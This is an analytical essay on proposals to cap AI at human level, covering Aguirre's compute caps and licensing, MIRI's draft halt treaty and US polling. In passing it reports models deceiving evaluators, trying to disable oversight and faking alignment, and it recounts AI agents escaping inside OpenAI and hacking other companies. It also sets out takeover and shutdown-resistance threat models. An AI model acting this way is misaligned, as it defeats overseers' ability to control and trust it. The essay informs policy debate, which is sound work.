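# Whether to stop AI at human level and forgo superintelligence

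## What human-level AI, superintelligence and a ceiling mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, is AI that roughly matches skilled people across most intellectual tasks. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess.

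*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a report from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, describes human-level AI as a concrete goal for the next decade at many of the largest AI organisations. Some people who welcome that goal do not want superintelligence to follow, so they propose a ceiling, a deliberate limit on AI's capabilities at roughly the human level. Others would stop sooner, would let the limit move, or see no good reason to stop. They disagree mostly about danger and politics, but partly because neither "human level" nor "superintelligence" refers to a precise level of capability.

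The word "superintelligence" has recently become harder to use in the United States. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", wherever they had written "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the order's definition, which refers to the existing legal definition of AI as a machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". That includes a program that recommends films. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, stresses that the order changes only wording and leaves statutes, existing regulations and contracts as they were. The president's science adviser had 60 days to propose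 a legal definition of the new term.

Usage has split since then. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic member of Congress, predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for models at or near the high level of ability that "superintelligence" used to mean. In early December Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence, clearly in roughly Bostrom's sense, but under the executive order's definition such a ban would also cover film recommendation software. In official American usage, the term therefore no longer marks that threshold, and a federal document about "Super Intelligence" may concern ordinary software.

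### What "human level" leaves open

AI companies define AGI differently. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) compares several of their definitions. Microsoft's AI chief has described AGI as the point where AI can match people at all tasks. OpenAI's charter requires systems that outperform people, but only at "most economically valuable work". Google DeepMind defines it as AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. According to leaked documents, Microsoft and OpenAI also had a financial test, under which OpenAI could declare AGI only after $100 billion in profits. A regulator could learn very little from that test about what a model can do.

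None of these definitions specifies which human the machine has to match. It could be the best person at each task, a person picked at random, or an average over everybody. The choice greatly changes how capable the machine must be. Genewein and colleagues mean the median human on most cognitive tasks. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, sets a much higher standard in the 2025 essay Keep the Future Human. Aguirre defines full AGI as a combination of high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, each matching or exceeding top human capability.

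Nobody is a top performer in every field, so a machine that only just met Aguirre's standard would have broader expertise than anyone has ever had. Genewein and colleagues concede that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their definitions of AGI and superintelligence. The same machine could count as AGI in one document and as a weak superintelligence in another, so a treaty with a ceiling "at AGI" would permit or forbid it depending on which definition the drafters used.

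Superintelligence is defined just as loosely. Bostrom compares a machine with humans but doesn't say how many. Genewein and colleagues require a system to reliably outperform an organisation of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and to finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts may use only the technology of 2010. Some such limit is needed because people with unlimited tools could first build a superintelligence and then have it do the task. An entire research field is far more capable than a median individual, and much of what people fear or hope for from AI could come from systems between the two.

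Then there are speed and number, which have no real counterpart in a human being. A person thinks at roughly one pace and exists once. Developers can run a model faster by giving it more hardware, copy it with its memory intact, and pass on to every copy what one of them has learned. Genewein and colleagues estimate how quickly the room for copies is growing. Computing power per dollar has improved about 1.5 times a year, investment in hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year, and better methods have cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold a year. Multiplied together,

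1.5 × 2.5 × 3 ≈ 11,

which they round down to a factor of ten a year. Ten more years at that rate would give a factor of ten billion, so that for each copy of a model that can run today, there could be more copies than there are people on Earth.

That is an extrapolation, and each of the three factors is uncertain. But even if investment stopped growing, they expect the computing cost of a fixed job to fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a billion-dollar job would cost about a quarter of a million dollars after six years. Limiting how clever a single model may be would not prevent that fall. Genewein and colleagues also say that one superintelligence could consist of millions of instances working in parallel, so together they might exceed a ceiling set for each individual model.

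### Uneven ability in late 2026

AI is far above human level at some tasks and below it at others. People who study AI call this unevenness "jaggedness." An extreme case appeared in November 2026.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of the prime numbers, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) recounts that Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean rather than as an ordinary paper. Lean is a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, and the proof probably contains more of it than humans have ever written. Independent mathematicians ran the proof through several proof-checkers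 and announced the next day that every step was valid.

Genewein and colleagues collect other examples of recent AI work on a similar scale, including a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers, and the translation of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. AI also found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted the patches.

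Three days before Alpöge's announcement, the research group Epoch AI had published much less impressive results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six recent models tasks from Epoch's own work and held them to the standard Epoch expects of its employees. No model met the standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did best, averaging 82%, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks the models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the important findings. Some results were better. For example, two Claude models analysed a data centre about as well as a contractor would.

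Epoch's result is evidence against AGI in the sense of matching skilled staff, but much less clearly against AGI in DeepMind's median sense, because Epoch hires specialists and the median person would presumably fail its standard too. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported an earlier round in late October, in which the two leading models averaged 65%. If the rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points in about three weeks.

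The October article also helps explain how a model can prove the Riemann hypothesis and still fall short at planning a research project. Benchmarks tend to consist of tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models towards them. A formal proof is among the easiest things to grade because a computer can check it. It takes judgment to assess whether a chart makes the right point or whether a research plan is worth a month of somebody's time.

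AI abilities are uneven even across technical fields. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that the model scored a record 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but 164 for software engineering, behind a rival Claude model's 167. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, but they still called it bad at software engineering.

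Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about the use of AI, described Claude Fable 5.2 as "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That description seems about right, and it complicates any plan for a ceiling at human level, because AI has already passed human level in some areas.

If the ceiling means that no ability may exceed the best human's, software passed it years ago. Fletcher and Khan point out that Google's search engine has been better than any single person at recalling facts for at least a decade, and nobody calls it AGI. If a system crosses the ceiling only when all its abilities exceed the human level, a model could prove theorems beyond any living mathematician and find security flaws faster than any team, yet remain under the ceiling because it plans research badly. Genewein and colleagues expect AI to develop in roughly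 this way, with the first AGI already superhuman at many tasks. Probably no one will ever build a machine that matches people at every task without exceeding them at any.

A workable ceiling has to limit something else. It could restrict particular abilities that people fear, such as breaking into computers. It could restrict breadth, allowing systems that surpass people in a few fields but not in nearly all of them. *Keep the Future Human* proposes limiting the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence in a single system, which would allow a highly intelligent but narrow tool, or a broad one that acts only on instructions.

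### How models become more capable

Aguirre's essay proposes hard caps on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. According to Genewein and colleagues, training compute for the largest models has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. It appeals to regulators because they can count it, but it is an imperfect measure of a model's ability because better methods achieve the same performance with less compute each year.

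Developers use that compute in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, and in doing so picks up language, facts and some reasoning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program or proving a theorem, and training rewards the successful attempts, which makes the model more likely to use the same approach again.

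Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Solving it would not end the argument over a ceiling, because some of the dangers Aguirre lists, such as the concentration of power in a few companies, would remain even if AI did exactly what its owners wanted.

Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better. It matters to a ceiling at human level because a human-level system can presumably do the work of a human AI researcher, and so could be used to build AI that exceeds the ceiling.

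### Kinds of ceiling

A permanent ceiling includes no terms for lifting it. It suits people who would object to superintelligence however good safety research became, for instance because they do not want humanity to hand over its future even to a benevolent machine.

A conditional ceiling stays in place until stated conditions are met. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes one. Under it, humanity could eventually choose to build more powerful and more independent systems, but only by a deliberate collective decision, and only after it has the scientific understanding and the institutions to do so safely. The more demanding the conditions are, the longer the ceiling is likely to last, and if nobody can say what evidence would satisfy them, it is permanent in practice.

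A rising limit moves up in steps as developers show that their safeguards work. Everybody expects the next step, and the dispute is about how much proof to require before taking it. A conditional ceiling can also be raised, but AI stays where it is unless humanity decides otherwise, perhaps decades later.

A halt to all frontier development stops work on models more capable than today's. It isn't defined by human ability, so jaggedness is less of a problem for it. It also takes effect at once, whereas a ceiling at human level lets companies continue until they reach it. People sometimes ask for both. In the appeal that Giella reports, Sanders wanted Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. If Mollick's "almost" is correct, the two demands have become similar, because the best current models are already close to human level.

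These kinds of limit enter into four positions:

- Stop at human level: build AI that broadly matches people, and forbid anything far beyond it, either for good or until stated conditions hold.
- Stop earlier: keep AI short of general human ability, by halting frontier development now or by building only narrower and less autonomous tools.
- Let the limit rise: permit each increase in capability once developers have shown that they can handle it safely, with no fixed point at which progress must end.
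- Build superintelligence: accept no ceiling, on the view that the benefits justify the risks or that somebody else would build it anyway.

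## The case for stopping at human level

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, makes the fullest case for stopping at human level in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He argues that people can get most of what they want from AI without building a system that surpasses them in every area, and that nobody knows how to control such a system. Whoever built one probably couldn't undo the decision, and everyone else would have to live with it without having agreed to it. He concludes that humanity should not build one for now, and should do so later only if it chooses to and knows how to do it safely.

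### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Because "human level" is vague, Aguirre looks at three properties instead. Autonomy is the ability to carry out long tasks or take complex actions without much human oversight. Generality is the breadth of tasks a system can handle, including tasks it wasn't trained for. Intelligence is competence, which he counts as strong when a system matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks.

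Plenty of software is strong in just one of three qualities: autonomy, generality or intelligence. A self-driving car acts on its own but can only drive. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, performs at expert level in one narrow field. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, was general but fell short of experts and did little on its own. When Aguirre wrote, only humans combined all three at a high level, and he thinks this combination makes people so effective. A machine that had it could take over a whole job rather than help with part of it, and could pursue a goal across many fields in ways its owner did not plan or understand.

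If an AI system lacks autonomy, generality or high intelligence, people keep an important role. A brilliant general system that only answers questions leaves someone else to act on the answers. An autonomous expert in a single field can do damage, but its engineers know roughly what kind of damage to guard against. A general assistant of modest ability makes mistakes that its owner can notice. Aguirre doesn't claim that such systems are safe. He compares them to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger, and expects those with two of the three properties to need a lot of management.

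He concedes in a footnote that the properties are hard to keep separate. Pushing very hard on one tends to raise the others, and developers may find it easy to turn a capable general model into an autonomous agent. This problem has grown since he published the essay in March 2025, when general models still worked mainly as assistants. A model that can translate a 500,000-line program in under two weeks is autonomous on any reasonable reading of his definition, and the leading models are certainly general. It is debatable whether they are also strong in intelligence, since Epoch AI found that none of them meets its standard for staff, but some may already have all three properties.

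### What Aguirre would allow and forbid

Aguirre sorts general-purpose AI into four grades. He would allow "human-competitive" systems, which perform a wide range of tasks about as well as an average person. "Expert-competitive" systems do most tasks at expert level but with limited autonomy, and he would allow them under regulation that tightens as they improve. "Full AGI" does roughly all human intellectual work at or above expert level without help. Aguirre asks readers to imagine the ten most capable people they know combined into one tireless worker who costs less than the minimum wage. He wants to prevent full AGI and the fourth grade, superintelligence, which he defines as AI that outperforms even humanity's collective expertise.

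To prevent superintelligence in particular, he proposes two caps on computing. One limits the total computing behind any model's output to 10²⁷ operations, which restricts how capable the model can become. The other limits a running system to 10²⁰ operations a second, which restricts how fast it can work.

The first number, 10²⁷ operations, was higher than the training compute of any model at the time. The leading models had taken about 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations, so developers could still have increased training compute ten to a hundred times. Aguirre doesn't claim to know that danger begins at 10²⁷, and says a higher or lower figure might prove right as researchers learn how ability grows with compute.

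The second number is easier to relate to a person. The original GPT-4 needed about 560 trillion operations to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word, and Aguirre reckons that seven tokens a second keeps up with human thought:

560 × 10¹² × 7 ≈ 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, need far more computation. By his estimate, OpenAI's o3 spent 10²¹ to 10²² operations on each puzzle in a test called ARC-AGI, and a competent person solves such a puzzle in 10 to 100 seconds. To match that person's speed, o3 would have to run at about 10²⁰ operations a second, which is the cap. Under the same cap, a model like the original GPT-4 could produce text at about 25,000 times human speed, or run as 25,000 copies at human speed.

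A company could get around the cap by training an enormous model and using its outputs to teach a smaller one that stays under the limit. To prevent this, Aguirre would count the computing used to train the large model toward the smaller one's total, along with any computing used to prepare the data.

Aguirre thinks governments could enforce the caps because the specialised chips are scarce and expensive, and only a few companies make them. But he admits that the caps will work less well over time. Genewein and colleagues estimate that methods improve threefold each year. At that rate, 10²⁷ operations in December 2026 achieve as much as about seven times that number would have when Aguirre published his essay. He would let an international agency lower the cap to compensate, and he accepts that computing might eventually stop being a useful measure.

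The caps have also become more restrictive. If training compute for the largest models kept growing about fourfold a year, it has risen roughly elevenfold since March 2025, from 10²⁶ operations to slightly more than 10²⁷. A limit that once left developers plenty of room would now stop them from training much larger models.

Aguirre doesn't expect the caps to stop AGI, because unless a limit on computing is quite low, AGI powerful enough to disrupt society could probably fit under it. For AGI he relies on liability and licensing. Developers of systems that are strong in all three properties would face strict liability, under which they pay for any harm even if nobody can show that they were careless. American law already treats explosives and wild animals this way. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence, and criminally liable in the worst cases. A developer could avoid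 this regime by showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive, at least ten times below the caps, or reliably controllable. Aguirre hopes that most companies would then give up on full AGI until they could make it safe.

Licensing follows the same logic. Developers could train a system strong in one property without permission, would have to register one strong in two, and would need government approval before training one strong in all three. To release such a system, they would also have to guarantee that the risk of major harm stays below a set level and include a kill switch that nobody can remove. They could not build any system above either cap until governments agreed internationally to lift that cap.

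Aguirre writes of prohibiting full AGI, but his licensing scheme would allow it if the developer could prove it safe. Nobody can do that at present, so in practice the scheme bans full AGI.

### How well the argument holds up

Aguirre claims in the chapter *Engineering the future* that people might lose "surprisingly little" by stopping. He says better nuclear physics doesn't require an artificial physicist, because human physicists could use better tools. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Williams describes gives this some support, since a mathematician found it with a model that few people would call superintelligent. But that model is also one of the most capable general systems in existence, so the example is better evidence for stopping near human level than for stopping well below it.

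Aguirre concedes that stopping at human level would delay cures for many diseases, and he calls this "a real cost". He doesn't estimate how large it is, and people who want superintelligence think it is enormous. A ceiling also wouldn't remove the problems of weaker AI. Aguirre still expects large job losses over a period of years, and he answers "maybe" to the question of whether society can manage powerful tools.

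Aguirre makes a two-part argument about control in the chapter *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* First, developers can train a system to act as if it cares about people, but they have no method for making it actually care, and a sufficiently capable system could fake it. Second, almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to acquire resources and resist being shut down. Superintelligence would also be harder to control because of its speed. A chief executive can run a large company without following everything in it, but would soon lose track if everyone else worked a hundred times faster. Aguirre thinks a person in charge of a superintelligence would have even less control than that, and compares them to a fern in charge of General Motors.

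Aguirre backs this up with Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from control theory. Roughly, a controller must have as many possible responses as the controlled system has ways to vary. The law seems to prove less than he wants, because a controller only has to deal with the variation that affects the outcomes it cares about. This is why shareholders can dismiss managers whose jobs they couldn't do themselves. Aguirre writes that the impossibility of control "approaches a mathematical fact", but he concedes in a footnote that the formal results are less thorough than that, and that a very different kind of AI might be provably safe. His argument shows that control is unsolved, which is enough to justify a conditional ceiling but not a permanent one.

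Much of Aguirre's evidence comes from systems below his proposed ceiling, which is a more awkward problem for his case. He cites tests in which existing models deceived their evaluators, tried to disable oversight and pretended to be aligned. If control already fails at this level, a defender of the ceiling has to argue that people can still catch and repair the failures as long as AI is not generally smarter than they are. That is plausible, but Aguirre doesn't show at what point it stops being true.

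His case for waiting is stronger. Governments can hardly recall a system once copies of it have spread, and even one that its developer keeps locked away tempts people to use or steal it. If humanity waits and superintelligence later proves safe, almost everyone still gets the benefits, whereas a catastrophe might leave nobody to learn from it. One can accept this argument without believing that disaster is likely.

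The case for stopping depends on the risk falling in the meantime, which requires progress in safety research as well as delay. The limit has to last long enough for that progress, even though better methods make it easier to break every year. Even if waiting is better for almost everyone, it is not better for the people who would die waiting for a cure.

The last argument for stopping is that the public hasn't consented to superintelligence. In Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), a press release from Aguirre's institute, Aguirre says, "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK." People don't usually get a vote on new inventions, but they have a better claim to one here because those who don't want superintelligence couldn't avoid or reverse its effects. A ban would also bind people who do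 want it, including some who are ill and hoping for a cure, so it matters what the public thinks.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the institute published the position as a public appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories want a ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can do it safely and keep control of the result, and until the project has "strong public buy-in". The institute reports 71,390 signatures on its website, 5,000 of them from a parallel petition.

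The signatories have little else in common. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist. Hardin lists the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, several religious leaders and five Nobel laureates. This range of names is good evidence that the worry crosses political lines, but weaker evidence of what experts as a whole believe, since people chose whether to sign.

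The Statement's introduction describes superintelligence as AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The press release requires only that it outperform all humans at "most" such tasks. A system that beat everyone at two thirds of cognitive tasks but did poorly at the rest would be superintelligent under the press release's definition but not under the Statement's. Neither document defines a test for superintelligence.

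The conditions are vague as well. The signatories don't specify who would decide that scientists agree, how many dissenters would be too many, or which country's public has to approve. Russell describes the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a requirement for adequate safety measures. Bengio talks about what it would take "to safely advance toward superintelligence", so he apparently regards it as a possible goal. The actor Stephen Fry, who also signed, sees no need to pursue it and thinks that by definition people could neither understand nor control it. If he is right, the first condition could never be met and the limit would be permanent.

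The Statement doesn't mention AGI, so someone who wants companies to build human-level AGI and then stop could sign it without reservation. That person would have trouble agreeing with Aguirre's essay.

### What Americans tell pollsters

The best polls on superintelligence all come from the United States. Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, questioned 2,000 adults for *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which the Future of Life Institute published. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) is the most useful on the effect of wording, because the pollsters offered the same people several different choices. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported a survey by the polling firm Data for Progress about a bill by Bernie Sanders and the congressman Greg Casar. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) covered a second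 Bryson Gillette poll.

| Poll | Sample | Question or proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | 2,000 adults | How should developers proceed with "superhuman AI"? | 64% say never, or only once it is safe and controllable (30% say never) |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Developers should hold off on smarter-than-human AI until they show they can control it | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
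| Same poll | Same sample | A temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's, or no regulation? | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| Same poll | Same sample | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards? | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | Pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Companies building AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything" | 58% oppose |

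In the AI Policy Institute's poll, support for a ban on AI more powerful than today's systems falls from 63% to 21% when the alternative changes from no regulation to mandatory standards. The standards would require companies to prevent AI from helping to make bioweapons or evading human control, so voters could have the safety they wanted without stopping progress. The pollsters conclude that people who chose the ban were mostly rejecting an unregulated industry. That seems right, though a narrower ban, on superintelligence alone, might do better against the same standards.

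The 82% figure is the least informative in the table because few people will disagree that companies should be able to control a dangerous machine before they build it. Even someone who thinks control will be easy can agree. The 58% who oppose companies building superintelligence answered a question without that condition, which may be why the figure is lower. The Data for Progress question combined two measures, so it can't show how many people support each one.

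The background information respondents receive may also affect their answers. In the 2025 poll, Bryson Gillette first told respondents that many researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or weeks, and that critics warn of "extreme risks". The description also mentioned "enormous benefits", so it wasn't one-sided, but most people don't think about AI in those terms. Respondents who knew more about current AI were more worried. 79% of those who scored high on a test of their knowledge of what AI can do considered possible human extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who scored low.

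The institute's president, Max Tegmark, summarised that poll by saying 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He evidently reached that figure by subtracting the 5% who want companies to build it as quickly as possible. The remaining 95% includes people who are undecided or happy for companies to develop it through normal business processes. The 64% in the table is a better measure of opposition.

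Broader polls suggest that most Americans want to slow AI down. The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63% in February 2026, and Ortutay and Sanders' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported 64% in October. Mentioning China doesn't seem to change much. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) reported a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach to rapid development "to stay ahead of countries like China". However, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026) found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

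The Statement's second condition, public buy-in, is therefore clearly unmet in the United States. Americans want somebody to show that superintelligence is safe before anyone builds it, and many would accept a ban if the alternative were no rules. Whether they prefer a ban to strict regulation is much less clear, and these polls don't measure what people in other countries would agree to.

### How much AGI the position gives up

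An obvious objection is that Aguirre wants the benefits of AGI while forbidding much of what people mean by it. This depends partly on how AGI is defined. If it only has to match the median person at most cognitive tasks, as Genewein and colleagues define it, he would allow a good deal of it. In his closing chapter, *The choice before us*, he writes of keeping general capability at "approximately human level". But by his own definition of full AGI, he is asking humanity to forgo AGI as well as superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, has a similar problem, because it defines superintelligence to include AI that merely matches human performance across a broad range of tasks.

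The rest of the objection is about autonomy. Many companies want AI that can do a whole job without supervision, and much of the expected profit depends on it. Aguirre would give up most of that because he doesn't want AI to replace people wholesale. His position is consistent, but it will disappoint anyone who hoped for AI colleagues as independent as human ones.

Public opinion doesn't clearly favour building AGI and stopping there. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a poll in which 17% of respondents thought that nobody should ever develop "expert-level AI" and another 40% wanted to wait until it was safe. The combined 57% is not far below the 64% for superhuman AI. If a lack of public consent is a reason not to build superintelligence, it is nearly as good a reason not to build autonomous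 AI at the level of human experts.

Aguirre describes how full AGI could go well. Its developers would have to build it carefully and keep it under control, many parties would have to agree on how to govern it, and somebody would have to prevent it from developing into superintelligence. People who want AGI but not superintelligence hope for this outcome. Aguirre thinks it is out of reach at present, because companies and countries are racing each other and AGI could help design its own successor.

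## The case for stopping earlier

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, shares Aguirre's fear that AGI could help design its own successor, and concludes that development should stop before anyone has AGI. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 to speed up the arrival of AI, but came to believe that it could kill everyone. Since 2024, according to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), the institute has been trying to persuade policymakers and the public that a global halt to frontier AI is needed.

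Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made the case to general readers in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. Developers train a model rather than writing its goals directly, so they can't be sure what it will pursue in situations that didn't come up in training. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an essay that both men helped write, argues that AI progress won't stall at human ability, that a superintelligence would very probably pursue goals, that these would very probably be the wrong ones, and that the result would be lethal. It might kill people without hating them, either to stop them from building a rival or because its plans took no account of them.

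*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), MIRI's detailed proposal, argues that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, since governments take strict precautions against far smaller risks from nuclear power. But a 10% risk from superintelligence only supports a limit somewhere below superintelligence. Showing that the limit has to come before AGI takes further argument.

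### Why human level may be too late

Scher and colleagues argue against waiting to pause because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so nobody could time a halt to just before AGI arrives. Developers would discover a model's abilities by testing it after training, and by then the dangerous system would exist.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), an essay for the book's first anniversary, recounts that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, soon reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI disclosed this only at the end of July, and in August it emerged that the incidents had been worse than the company first implied. Anyone waiting for general agreement that AI had reached human level would have seen no reason to act before any of this happened.

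The time left to act could also be short. Bensinger and colleagues cite the board game Go, in which AI took about a year to get from never beating even the weakest professionals in a match to never losing one to the best. AI may take longer to pass people at work that is harder to grade than Go, whose rules settle who has won. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Many other experts are sceptical.

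For comparison, American and Soviet negotiators worked on and off for nine years to conclude START, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty. Governments that began negotiating only once AGI existed would probably run out of time. Timing is also a problem for MIRI's position, because if Christiano is right, even a treaty that governments start drafting now might come too late.

Scher and colleagues expect that AI able to do AI research could produce superintelligence within months or a few years, though people disagree about the speed. Their worry about enforcement doesn't depend on that speed. As long as models can't contribute much to AI research, officials mainly have to prevent the training of new ones, which takes thousands of chips. Once a model can discover much better training methods, officials also have to control what people use it for, because those methods could make up for a shortage of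 chips. That would require far more intrusive monitoring. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that existing models didn't obviously seem capable enough to need it. That is harder to say about a model that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, so waiting may already have made enforcement more difficult.

Delay makes a halt harder to enforce, even without AGI. As methods improve, the smallest group of chips that inspectors have to watch shrinks to about a third of its size each year. If this continued, they would eventually have to police home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try. Meanwhile, more chips spread around the world, and governments have more reason to build secret data centres.

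All this is good evidence that a halt gets harder every year. It doesn't show which point is the last safe one, and because of that uncertainty MIRI proposes setting the limits low.

### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI published the draft in November 2025. Many of its fifteen articles are modelled on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The United States and China would lead, and other countries would join. An Executive Council, at first with only those two as members, would decide by consensus and oversee a technical body that sets the detailed rules.

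Article I prohibits developing superintelligence and activities that "materially advance" toward it. The drafters define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so they presume that any unauthorised training above their limits is an attempt to build it. This largely avoids the problem of defining "human level", because inspectors would count chips and arithmetic operations instead.

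| Subject | Limit | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Above 10²² operations | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it, and may monitor it |
| Training a model | Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ operations | Banned |
| A group of linked AI chips | More than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025 | Must be in a declared and monitored facility |
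| Registering and moving those chips | 120 days | Deadline for each member country |
| Inspections of suspicious sites | 20 a year in each country | Access within 24 hours |
| Leaving the agreement | 12 months' notice | The country must first give up or disable its large groups of chips |

#### Training

The ban starts at 10²⁴ training operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that limit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about three times as many operations as the ban would allow. People could keep using existing models, so most users might notice little at first, but developers couldn't train successors on the same scale or substantially retrain the models they had. The technical body could allow exceptions for safety tests, self-driving cars and medicine. Scher and colleagues would rather limit models' abilities directly,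 but nobody can measure those before training. They describe their figures as best guesses that need more study.

#### Chips

The limit of 16 chips follows from the limit on training. Under favourable conditions an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so to reach the banned level 16 of them would need

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 6 × 10⁷ seconds,

which is about two years. They would reach 10²² operations in about a week, so a small laboratory could still train modest models without asking anyone.

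Owners of large data centres could keep them, under supervision, while smaller groups of chips might have to move into bigger facilities. Members would also track new chips from the factory onward. This is feasible because the industry depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only ASML makes the machines that print them. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement, which gives those countries a reason to join.

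Finding the chips that already exist is harder. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably locate data centres with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. Enforcing a limit of 16 chips therefore depends heavily on sales records, police work and informers.

Inspectors would then have to check that declared chips run only permitted models. They could use cameras, measure power consumption and repeat some of the declared computations to see whether the results match. They could also require slow connections between chips, since training needs much faster ones than running a finished model does. If inspectors couldn't verify what a group of chips was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

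#### Research

Limits on computing would soon lose their effect if researchers kept finding methods that need less of it. Scher and colleagues point to the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which by one estimate cut the computing required about sevenfold. They would restrict research into better ways to train general-purpose AI, training spread over many small sites, and the design and manufacture of more efficient AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this work governments must monitor and which they must ban. Members couldn't fund, publish or teach banned research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

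To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Monitoring the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies seems manageable, but about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions more know the basics. Scher and colleagues admit that a few people working on a different approach with ordinary computers would be hard to catch.

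#### Inspections and violations

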